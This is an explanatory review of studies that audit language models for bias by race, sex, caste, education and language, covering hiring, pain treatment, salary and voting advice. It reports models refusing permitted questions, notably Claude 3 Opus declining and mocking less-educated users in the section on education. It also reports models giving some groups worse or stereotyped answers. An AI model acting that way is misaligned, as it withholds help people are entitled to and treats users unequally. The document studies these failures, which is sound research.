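The bicycle gap is largest when the prompt doesn't describe the bicycle. In that version, GPT-4 suggested an average of $226 for a white man's bicycle, $86 for a Black man's, $81 for a white woman's and $61 for a Black woman's. Few real buyers would ask for a price without describing the bicycle, and adding a description shrank the racial gap to $4.

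With the house, however, a description created a gap of almost $27,000. Some of GPT-4's replies included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. Salinas and colleagues conclude that a number in the prompt removes the disparity in most scenarios, but in the council race the number introduced one. A valuation almost settles what to offer for a house, whereas campaign funds of $300,000 mean little without the opponent's total, so the model's answer was still a guess.

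Averaged over everything except sports, Black women's names received the worst results. But GPT-4 ranked basketball players higher if they had Black-sounding names, and when the prompt described a chess player's skill, it gave Black-sounding names an 83 percent chance of winning and white-sounding names 81 percent. Men's names got 85 percent and women's names 79 percent, a larger gap. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Google's PaLM-2, Mistral Large and the open-weight Llama 3 70B gave broadly similar results.

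Researchers at Anthropic had already found a different pattern in their own model, Claude 2.0. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, with blanks for a person's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to favour older people. Both differences shrank considerably when the prompt stated that discrimination is illegal or asked the model to think about how to avoid it.

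Some of those questions had faults. The method requires "yes" to be the good outcome for the person concerned, but human raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios, according to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). One question asks whether to suspend someone's account permanently, so a model that said "yes" more often for Black account holders would have scored as favouring them. That later study excluded five scenarios for this and other faults, probably too few to have produced the overall pattern.

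In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They obtained the applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and title and removing other clues, such as a mention of a husband. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

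Gaebler and colleagues tested six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two open-weight models from Mistral. The models rated female candidates above male ones, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones. The researchers call the differences moderate, and plot them on a scale that extends to only about a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). On GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, added an instruction to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

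Salinas and colleagues and the Texas study by Gaebler and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but found overall differences in opposite directions. A model may therefore have no single bias for or against a group that an auditor could measure once and assume applies everywhere. Salinas and colleagues mostly asked for guesses about the world, such as what a seller will accept or who will win, and stereotypes are a natural, if unfair, source of such guesses. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a judgement of merit in a setting where discrimination is a familiar concern. They suggest that the final training stage, in which developers teach a model to give desirable answers, may leave biases of its own.

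### Pain treatment: almost no difference by race or sex

Doctors in the United States treat pain less fully in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones, and a model that learned from medical text could repeat this. Young and Matthews, whose methods the previous section described, tested for this in early November 2026. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinical expert. They asked the model to rate each Q-Pain patient's pain from 0 to 10, decide whether to offer an opioid, choose a low or high dose, and explain its answers in one sentence. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name.

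In a pilot, four open-weight models repeated the patient's own pain rating in 61 to 100 percent of replies when the case included it. These copied ratings could reveal little about bias in how the models assess pain, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

The main study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Three of the models were closed: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Young and Matthews compared every other identity with a white man on the same case, which gave 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 were significant at the 5 percent level before correction, and none were after correction across the whole study. Young and Matthews do not compare the 25 with the number expected by chance, partly because all the comparisons for a case share the same replies about the white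 man.

The evidence supports a claim of no meaningful difference in pain ratings. All 574 differences were equivalent to zero within one point, and on the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The table gives the largest differences from the rating for the white man in the three closed models on those cases.

| Closed model | Cue | White man's pain rating | High dose for white man | Largest difference in rating | Largest difference in opioid offers |
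|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stated | 7.59 | 26% | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) | −2.0 points (white woman) |
| | Name | 7.59 | 22% | +0.07 (Hispanic woman) | +4.0 points (Hispanic woman) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stated | 7.61 | 33% | −0.07 (Asian woman) | +2.0 points (white woman) |
| | Name | 7.59 | 31% | +0.05 (Hispanic man) | −5.3 points (Asian woman) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stated | 8.30 | 50% | −0.09 (white woman) | +1.3 points (Black man) |
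| | Name | 8.28 | 49% | −0.09 (Asian woman) | −6.7 points (Black woman) |

The results for opioid decisions are much less certain. In the earlier part of the study, with four open-weight models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With the 50 Q-Pain cases, most differences were equivalent to zero within ten points. However, they cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, and a model could have a bias nearly as large as that 11-point gap and still pass the ten-point test. Within five points, they could show equivalence for 170 of 238 differences in opioid offers and only 118 of 238 differences in high doses.

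Gemini 2.5 Flash has the least conclusive result of the closed models. When names signaled patients' race and sex, it offered opioids to Black women 6.7 percentage points less often than to white men. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, but the test could not show that it was negligible either. The expert's answer in all 50 Q-Pain cases is to offer the low dose, so the cases cannot be used to detect whether a model wrongly gives opioids to some patients who should not have them.

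Young and Matthews also applied a less strict correction separately within each configuration. Six differences remained statistically significant, all in favour of Black patients and all in open-weight models. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered Black men an opioid 10.3 percentage points more often than white men.

Results from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, show how an audit could mistake the effect of one name for a small bias against white men. The model rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. But Young and Matthews had used two white men's names, and nearly the whole gap came from one of them, Greg Baker. Compared with the other, Todd Walsh, the average difference was a hundredth of a point.

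The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for the white man in 6 percent of replies, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93 percent. Both are open-weight models, and the closed models ranged only from 22 to 50 percent. Results varied even for the same model. A hosted copy of Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' computer, although the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital that changes its supplier could therefore change its patients' treatment by much more than any racial difference in this study.

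The three closed models are small and inexpensive, and none was its maker's leading model in November 2026. Young and Matthews also tested only one prompt wording, with no system prompt and no surrounding medical record. They did not preregister the study, so nobody can check which analyses they planned before seeing the data.

### Recent audits that do find differences

Young and Matthews also review other medical audits, many of which report differences. In their own triage audit, *EQUITRIAGE*, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions, depending on which of five closed models they tested. These rates include noise and do not show which sex fared worse, but 43.8 percent is far above any noise floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in a different clinical task.

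Other studies use questions like those in medical exams, which have a right answer. Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, a 2025 benchmark of 4,806 matched pairs made from 801 cases. They report that accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points across twelve models. If each group's score rests on about 800 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points but not one of 19. In a 2026 study by Purkayastha and colleagues, adding a demographic description to the question changed 20.3 percent of answers across six models, though some of those answers might have changed anyway.

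Models sometimes respond differently because of details other than race or sex. Young and Matthews report that Jarrett and colleagues (2026) compared models' triage priorities with patients' later outcomes. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led the models to reorder patients in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Since homelessness and psychiatric diagnoses are not equally common in all groups, a model that ignores race could still disadvantage some racial groups. A test that changes only the name would not detect this.

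A 2026 study of palliative care gave GPT-4o prompts designed to provoke bias, and experts judged a third of its replies to be biased. This shows that someone trying to elicit bias from a closed model can succeed, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary doctor would encounter it.

There is less evidence outside medicine. The large hiring audits that Young and Matthews cite date from 2024. One used 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. Another found that hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the prompt. The recent hiring audits that they cite as finding differences tested open-weight models. The only recent lending audit they cite, by Vohra and Ravikiran, found no significant difference by name in lending, hiring or triage.

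### Why do the results disagree?

The Q-Pain cases give some support to the idea that newer training may explain the weaker differences in recent tests. In 2021, tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on these cases found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and sex. Newer models answered the same cases without a detectable disadvantage to minority or female patients. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, so comparing them with newer models reveals little about progress since 2023.

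GPT-4's results are evidence that newer training isn't the only reason some tests find less bias. In a study first published in 2024, Cameron Young and colleagues (not the Young of Young and Matthews) gave 40 real patient cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex. Neither attribute had a detectable effect on the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Around the same time, GPT-4's bicycle valuations varied with the seller's name. The difference in task must explain at least part of this contrast, although the pain study stated the patient's race and the bicycle study only hinted at the seller's.

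The effect of a person's identity depends partly on how much other information the prompt contains. In the Q-Pain study, the clinical case accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the variation in pain ratings, leaving little for a name to explain. The bicycle prompt without details contained almost no information except the name. More information does not always reduce the effect, as the house prices show, and the models in the Texas study were given whole résumés and interviews.

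The Texas result may be closer to the pain result than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On Young and Matthews' own six cases, the standard deviation of ratings was about one point. If the Q-Pain ratings vary about as much, their largest difference, 0.17 points, is around a sixth of a standard deviation. That is similar in size to what Gaebler and colleagues found, and the differences that survived correction within a model also favoured a minority. Gaebler and colleagues had 801 applications, enough to detect gaps that 50 cases would miss. They reported small gaps as evidence of disparities, while Young and Matthews asked whether gaps of that size matter to a patient.

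A researcher who treats 100 replies about the same name as independent evidence about a racial group will be too confident. Better statistics would probably eliminate some of the earlier findings, such as the four-dollar gap for a bicycle with a description, but no correction would remove the difference between $226 and $61.

Young and Matthews suggest that short answers in a fixed format may suppress a bias that free text would reveal. But Salinas and colleagues also told GPT-4 to reply with only a number and still found large differences, which weakens this explanation. The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to send the 42 published templates to current models, using the same names and modern statistics.

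### August 2026: "I'm alone with…"

In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the free-text summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results, gave different advice about being alone with people of different origins. After a Reddit user noticed odd answers, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*, searched for "I'm alone with an African". The summary told them to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about Indians. According to Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, the summary for the same search about a Briton suggested making a cup of tea.

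On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing Google's summaries for an Italian and an Algerian. The summary for the Italian recommended enjoying the man's charm while trusting one's intuition, while the one for the Algerian gave police phone numbers in its second sentence.

Google had already replied on X on 20 August that such results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said that answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. Hajdari cites a HuffPost report that by 26 August the same prompts produced generic answers or requests for more context.

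The problem persisted in Italian. On 26 and 27 August, journalists at Facta, an Italian fact-checking site, tested prompts with about 45 nationalities. Capoccia (2026), in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that a woman who wrote that she was alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man received an identical warning with emergency numbers. Mentioning an Indian or Chinese man had triggered a warning in English but did not in Italian. When the journalists reversed the sexes, only the prompt about an Albanian woman triggered a warning.

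Prejudice against minorities alone doesn't explain some of Facta's results. Google's summary also warned about being alone with a Christian or a white person, but not with a Muslim or a Black person. A safety filter that reacts erratically to certain words or a hasty fix could produce these mixed results, but outsiders can't tell which it was.

The web pages behind a summary may also cause differences. In July 2026, people complained that Google's AI Overviews answered differently depending on whether a user wanted only a white doctor or only a Black one. Google said that the summary seemed to be picking up particular web pages and that Gemini itself did not give the same answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

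The French technology site Next put the "alone with" prompts directly to three chatbots. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, found that all three were, to varying degrees, more favourable to the Western nationalities tested than to several African ones. All three portrayed Romani people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, whereas ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only after Next rephrased it as a question. Hajdari's account of these tests includes no response from OpenAI or Anthropic.

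None of these news reports gives a noise floor, so we can't tell from them how large the differences were or how often a user would have met them. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the differences, since journalists at several outlets found similar patterns in English, French and Italian. Like the bicycle prompt without details, "I'm alone with an Algerian" gives the model little context, so it has to infer why someone would write this almost entirely from the nationality.

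A more systematic study of free text supports the same conclusion. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, asked 23 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for short stories about a character with one given attribute, such as a low income, and the models invented the rest. The project, called StereoTales, collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages. All 23 models reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). These stereotypes do not prove that a model would turn down a real applicant, but a fixed-format pain rating would not reveal them.

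## Do closed models answer users differently according to who they seem to be?

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a salary often don't mention their race, sex or age, but their writing may suggest them. Kearney and colleagues tested whether such hints change the answers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Closed models also answer some users differently, most clearly people who write in Spanish and, in one older model, people who describe themselves as poorly educated. The evidence on sex, caste and religion is harder to interpret.

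### Real conversations before factual questions

Kearney and colleagues took their hints about users' identities from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. It records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers placed every conversation before every question they tested, covering medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. For example, the model might receive a woman's whole conversation about another subject, followed by a question about whether a symptom needs a doctor. Each question was worded the same way for everyone.

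Each group received two scores. The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which the group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as white or male users. The bias score measures whether the answers differ in a consistent direction across all questions on a subject, so opposite differences cancel out.

In some subjects, the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users or for women and men. Yet the largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. Both can be true because the sensitivity score counts detectable differences, however small. With thousands of conversations behind each question, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. A larger collection of conversations would probably have raised the score without any change in the models.

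The differences don't follow a simple pattern of disadvantage. Llama 3 and Qwen3 both tended to advise non-white users to see a doctor more often than white users, though users of mixed ethnicity were an exception. Both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although eligibility doesn't depend on gender. Groups with high bias scores in Llama 3 tended to have high scores in Qwen3 in medicine (a correlation of 0.68) but low scores in law (−0.52). If one open-weight model's bias in legal answers is a poor guide to another's, neither model is likely to be a good guide to a closed one.

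The study also can't show that writing style caused the differences. People from different groups may talk about different things, and some may have stated their identity outright. Many PRISM participants were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for its exact topic. The great majority of Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans.

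### Education, English and country of origin

An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), tested two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, along with the small open-weight Llama 3 8B. The researchers put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. For comparison, the researchers also asked every question without a biography.

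On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Accuracy generally fell most for less educated users who were also non-native speakers.

Refusals showed a sharper contrast between the two closed models.

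| Model | Refusals, no biography | Refusals, less educated non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. Some replies imitated broken English or a rural dialect. Claude declined one question because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It correctly answered the same questions for other users, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the refusals. It refused to answer some foreign and less educated users on topics including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

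Country mattered less than education. When the biographies described highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 performed essentially the same for all three countries. Claude did significantly worse for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, but it did better for the Chinese users than with no biography. Claude was also less accurate for women than for men on TruthfulQA.

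GPT-4's results depended on which biographies the researchers used. In the first experiment, its accuracy for less educated users fell significantly on TruthfulQA but not on the science questions. When the researchers repeated the test with less educated users from the three countries, accuracy fell significantly only on the science questions. Something in the biographies other than education probably contributed to these results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write many of the biographies, and they acknowledge that these caricature the people they describe and may exaggerate the effects.

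Few users describe their background when they ask a question, but chatbots can now draw on details from earlier conversations. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested this kind of memory by giving 15 models a stored user profile before asking them questions about emotions. The profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models also scored differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers.

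*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of two later Claude models, both version 3.5, and three open-weight models. The researchers asked, for example, where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff had studied medicine. In one version the user was a school pupil with a science project, and in another a historian who had written books on Aschoff's field. Akpinar and colleagues accept that a model may use simpler words for the pupil, but it should name the same university to both users. They conclude that such self-descriptions can make a model's factual answers less reliable.

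### Advice about pay

Pay advice matters because someone who hears a low number may ask for less. For *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 prompts in which Indian technology workers and graduates ask what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge a client. The prompts keep the person's qualifications fixed and change one stated detail, such as caste, religion, gender, disability or whether the person is from a city or a village. In a small share of prompts, the detail describes the client instead of the user. Half the prompts are in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online.

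To compare two answers S_a and S_b, Nair and colleagues compute the gap as a percentage of their average:

$$\Delta\% = \frac{|S_a-S_b|}{(S_a+S_b)/2}\times 100$$

If a model predicts a 10 percent raise for one user and a 12 percent raise for another, the gap is 18 percent of the average of the two predictions. The table gives the results for the five closed models.

| Closed model | Average gap, both languages | English pairs more than 10% apart |
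|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.5% | 64.3% |

The formula for these gaps ignores their direction and, like the flip rate, counts random variation as a difference. Nair and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report a noise floor, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's 19 percent comes from the user's identity.

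The confidence intervals don't settle this. Gemini's is only 8.1 to 8.2 percent, but its calculation assumes that each pair of answers is independent. The 24 replies to the caste descriptions form 276 pairs, so one odd reply affects 23 of them.

A second measure, Kendall's W, gives better evidence that identity matters. It measures how consistently the same groups get the highest and lowest numbers across prompts, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest values, 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. All the reported values were statistically significant after correction, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the values are low, so a group's position varied considerably between prompts.

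Two models from the same developer can also treat the same groups differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Jains higher figures and Muslims, Christians and Sikhs lower ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar figures to all the main religions. For most models, the biggest gaps were between urban and rural users.

Some of these differences may reflect accurate forecasts of an unequal job market. Wages in India differ by caste and between cities and villages, so a model that correctly predicts what users will earn might give them different numbers. Accuracy is a better justification for different answers to "What salary should I expect?" than to "What should I ask for?", where a lower figure could help perpetuate the inequality. Users in the test also volunteer their caste or religion, and a model may treat this as a request for tailored advice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026)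 offers this explanation for the strong effect of stated identities in its own tests, but also reports that the models sometimes adapted even when identity was irrelevant.

In August 2026 an independent tester used hints instead of statements to test three newer models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Two invented users chatted with each model for several turns. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. The tester waited until afterwards to ask the model to guess what each user earned.

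Gemini guessed an income of $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, but its earlier salary advice to them differed by only 2 percent (about $147,500 and $145,000). Claude showed the same general pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to guess an income. The models evidently detected the hints about class, but the hints had little effect on their advice.

Suggestions for books and travel did change. Requests with emojis got more romance novels, while blunt ones got more science fiction and thrillers. Travel advice focused on safety and wellness for users who seemed to be women, and on surfing and nightlife for users who seemed to be men. The tester suspects that training makes models ignore identity where using it would look like discrimination, but not in matters of taste. That may be right, but emojis also convey mood, so a model could recommend lighter books to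 a cheerful user without inferring gender.

This was a small, informal test with no noise floor or significance tests, and the salary comparison used two invented people. The tester also asked about chest symptoms under several names and got 40 replies, all of which took the symptoms seriously. A model that dismissed such symptoms 7 percent of the time could still produce 40 replies like these by chance. OpenAI has studied the effect of users' names on a far larger scale.

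### Financial advice for women and men in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports a much larger test of an older model. It collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from invented Indians. Each reply included estimates of the person's wealth, savings and monthly income, both now and after following the advice. In the simplest part of the test, which varied gender but not caste or district, GPT-4o estimated that men started with 60.1 percent more than otherwise identical women and would have 46.8 percent more after following the advice.

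The results behind those averages differ greatly by age. The table shows how much higher or lower the estimates of total resources (wealth, savings and income together) were for men.

| Age of the persona | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| 30 | −5.7% | −0.7% |
| 70 | +54.2% | +48.7% |
| All 13 ages | +60.1% | +46.8% |

The gap between men and women was also much smaller at the median than on average. The median estimate of starting resources was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, compared with averages of about 265,000 and 165,000. A minority of personas, many of them old, had very large estimates that raised the averages.

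Age also casts doubt on one of Mahajan's main conclusions. When the prompts named one of 777 districts, the gap in starting resources fell from 60.1 to 2.5 percent, which Mahajan attributes to the extra information about place. But every persona in the district test was 25 years old. There was already hardly any starting gap at that age, and the gap after the advice was larger with a district (7.9 percent) than without one (3.6 percent).

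Some of the remaining differences may not be faults. The prompts don't say how much money the person has, so GPT-4o has to estimate this, and older Indian men probably own more than older Indian women. Mahajan cites the higher estimates for men as a sign that the data are realistic, because they match Indian surveys, but also counts them as evidence of bias.

The income projections are harder to excuse. GPT-4o used about the same starting income for 25-year-old men and women, but projected that the men would earn 12.3 percent more after following its advice. The pattern was similar at 30. A difference like this could discourage a young woman from aiming higher, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

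GPT-4o's answers also varied by caste. In a separate set of 7,020 replies, Mahajan compared people from the "General" category, which covers castes outside India's main affirmative-action groups, with members of the Scheduled Castes, many of whose ancestors Indian society treated as untouchable. On average, GPT-4o projected total resources after the advice to be 114,000 rupees lower for members of the Scheduled Castes. When the prompt didn't mention caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category, so the model seems to have treated the more privileged group as the default.

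Mahajan also had a second model judge whether the wording of the advice was biased. The judge reported that men got more advice about investment, networking and starting businesses, while women got more about emergency funds, self-help groups and working from home. It found bias in about 97 percent of the pairs in the district test. The rate may be that high because the advice differed almost every time, or because the judge tended to find bias whenever it compared a reply to a man with a reply to a woman. Testing the judge on pairs of replies to the same person would have shown which.

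Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 97 percent of 200 cases. But if the reviewers and the judge each found bias in 97 percent of cases, they would agree 94 percent of the time by chance. A simpler keyword count showed little difference in the topics of the advice.

### Voters who ask in English or Spanish

The language a user writes in can put them at a disadvantage even if the model assumes nothing about who is asking. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers wrote 15 questions that voters might ask in each of ten American states, on matters such as registration, identification and postal voting. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, and compared the replies with answers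 they had compiled from official sources.

Across the six models, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 percent, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61 to 38 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second most accurate model in English at 84 percent, fell by more than 20 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 14.

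Asking each question only once makes the results for individual models uncertain. With 150 questions in each language, GPT-5.5's drop of seven points is close to what chance could produce. The overall gap is more reliable because it is based on 900 answers in each language and appears in every model.

Most of the gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, any of which can decide whether a vote counts. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18 percent compared with 12 percent in English. Only 42 percent of Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English.

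How the models search the web may be part of the explanation. Answers without citations, which suggest the model did not search, were complete only a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

The gap nearly disappeared when the questions contained false claims about election fraud. The models rejected such claims in 91 percent of English replies and 89 percent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that models handle well-known claims better because journalists have already debunked them. The models may still do worse in Spanish on a new or local rumour.

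The comparison can't show how a model treats Hispanic users as such, because a Hispanic voter who writes in English might get the same answer as anyone else, and a tourist who writes in Spanish might get the worse one. But missing a deadline harms a Spanish-speaking voter just as much if the cause was a poor web search rather than the voter's identity.

### When the model plays the role

Developers and users also assign identities to the model itself, for example by telling it to answer as a farmer or a Muslim. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) found that some personas made ChatGPT's output up to six times as toxic. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave models reasoning problems to solve in character. GPT-3.5 rejected the stereotype that Black people are worse at mathematics, but when told to answer as a Black person, it sometimes declined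 a problem on the grounds that it lacked the mathematical knowledge.

Newer research tests how models carry out tasks while playing a role. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) assigned 23 roles to three models, of which only GPT-4o mini is closed. The models played a card game, did simulated household chores, shopped online, ran computer commands and searched databases. GPT-4o mini scored 78.2 in the card game without a role, 70.9 as a Black person, 66.7 as a white person and 59.1 as someone from America.

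Every racial or geographic role lowered the card-game score, and the white role lowered it more than the Black one. This looks more like an effect of playing any role than a stereotype about race. Cao and colleagues introduced each role with a short exchange that they left out of the baseline, so the extra text may itself have lowered the score. A neutral role, such as "a person", would have helped separate these effects.

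GPT-4o mini did better at household chores in the role of a woman than in the role of a man, which Cao and colleagues link to stereotypes about housework. But all the success rates in that test are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that it had only 50 tasks. If so, the model completed two more tasks than the baseline as a woman and three fewer as a man. Such small differences are weak evidence of a stereotype. On the technical tasks, roles usually changed the scores by less than five points.

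Other studies report effects of roles mainly in open-weight models. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), the largest Qwen1.5 model wrongly refused about 16 percent of requests when it played a non-binary person. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that models changed their position in a discussion less often when assigned an identity, especially "Black" or "older", though mostly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), models with assigned identities treated men and white people as less trustworthy when they talked to one another, the opposite of the pattern that a test for prejudice against minorities is designed to detect.

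Researchers also use role-playing models in place of people in opinion surveys, where the role is supposed to change the answers but may not change them correctly. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reversed the party of each respondent simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash and kept twelve other characteristics the same. Among respondents with the characteristics of Democrats, the new label changed the average shift in beliefs by 0.38 points. Among those with the characteristics of Republicans, the change was 0.13 points, which could have been chance.

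GPT-5.1 and Gemini also gave opposite results on whether beliefs about a respondent's own group shifted more than beliefs about the other group. A pollster who relied on either model alone could therefore get the wrong idea of how real voters change their minds.

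## How much of a result comes from the identity cue and the form of the test?

Audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions. In a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B chose candidates with women's names more often when selecting among job candidates. When given one candidate at a time, the models suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) calls this the clearest example of contradictory results.

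Changes between model generations explain some disagreements. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on paired résumés. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, and the direction changed in later models. But when the same models give opposite results in the same study, the difference must come from the test, either from how identity is signalled or from the task.

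### One race, four cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They expanded 501 questions about health, salaries and the law to 14,440 by varying details such as symptoms, jobs and cities. They combined these questions with names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, which produced 14.8 million prompts. The names came from three lists and the conversations from two public collections. A native speaker of African American Vernacular English checked all 546 phrases that a model had translated into the dialect and corrected two. They tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

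For each question i, the researchers calculated how far a cue c for group g moved the average answer from the answer without any cue:

$$\Delta_i^{c,g} = \bar{Y}_i^{c,g} - \bar{Y}_i^{\,\text{no cue}}$$

They then correlated these shifts across questions. If a name and a dialect both lead a model to treat the user as Black, and this affects its answers, the two cues should shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

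| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, two collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, average across different cues | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

In the last two rows, a note that the user's name is Tyrone changes the answers in almost the same way as a note with a white man's name, but quite differently from a change of dialect. The kind of cue therefore matters more than the race it signals. In a smaller check on GPT-5.2, the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue, while repeating the runs typically changed an average by less than $700. Under any single cue, the gap between Black and white users was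 at most 1.8 percent, or about $1,600.

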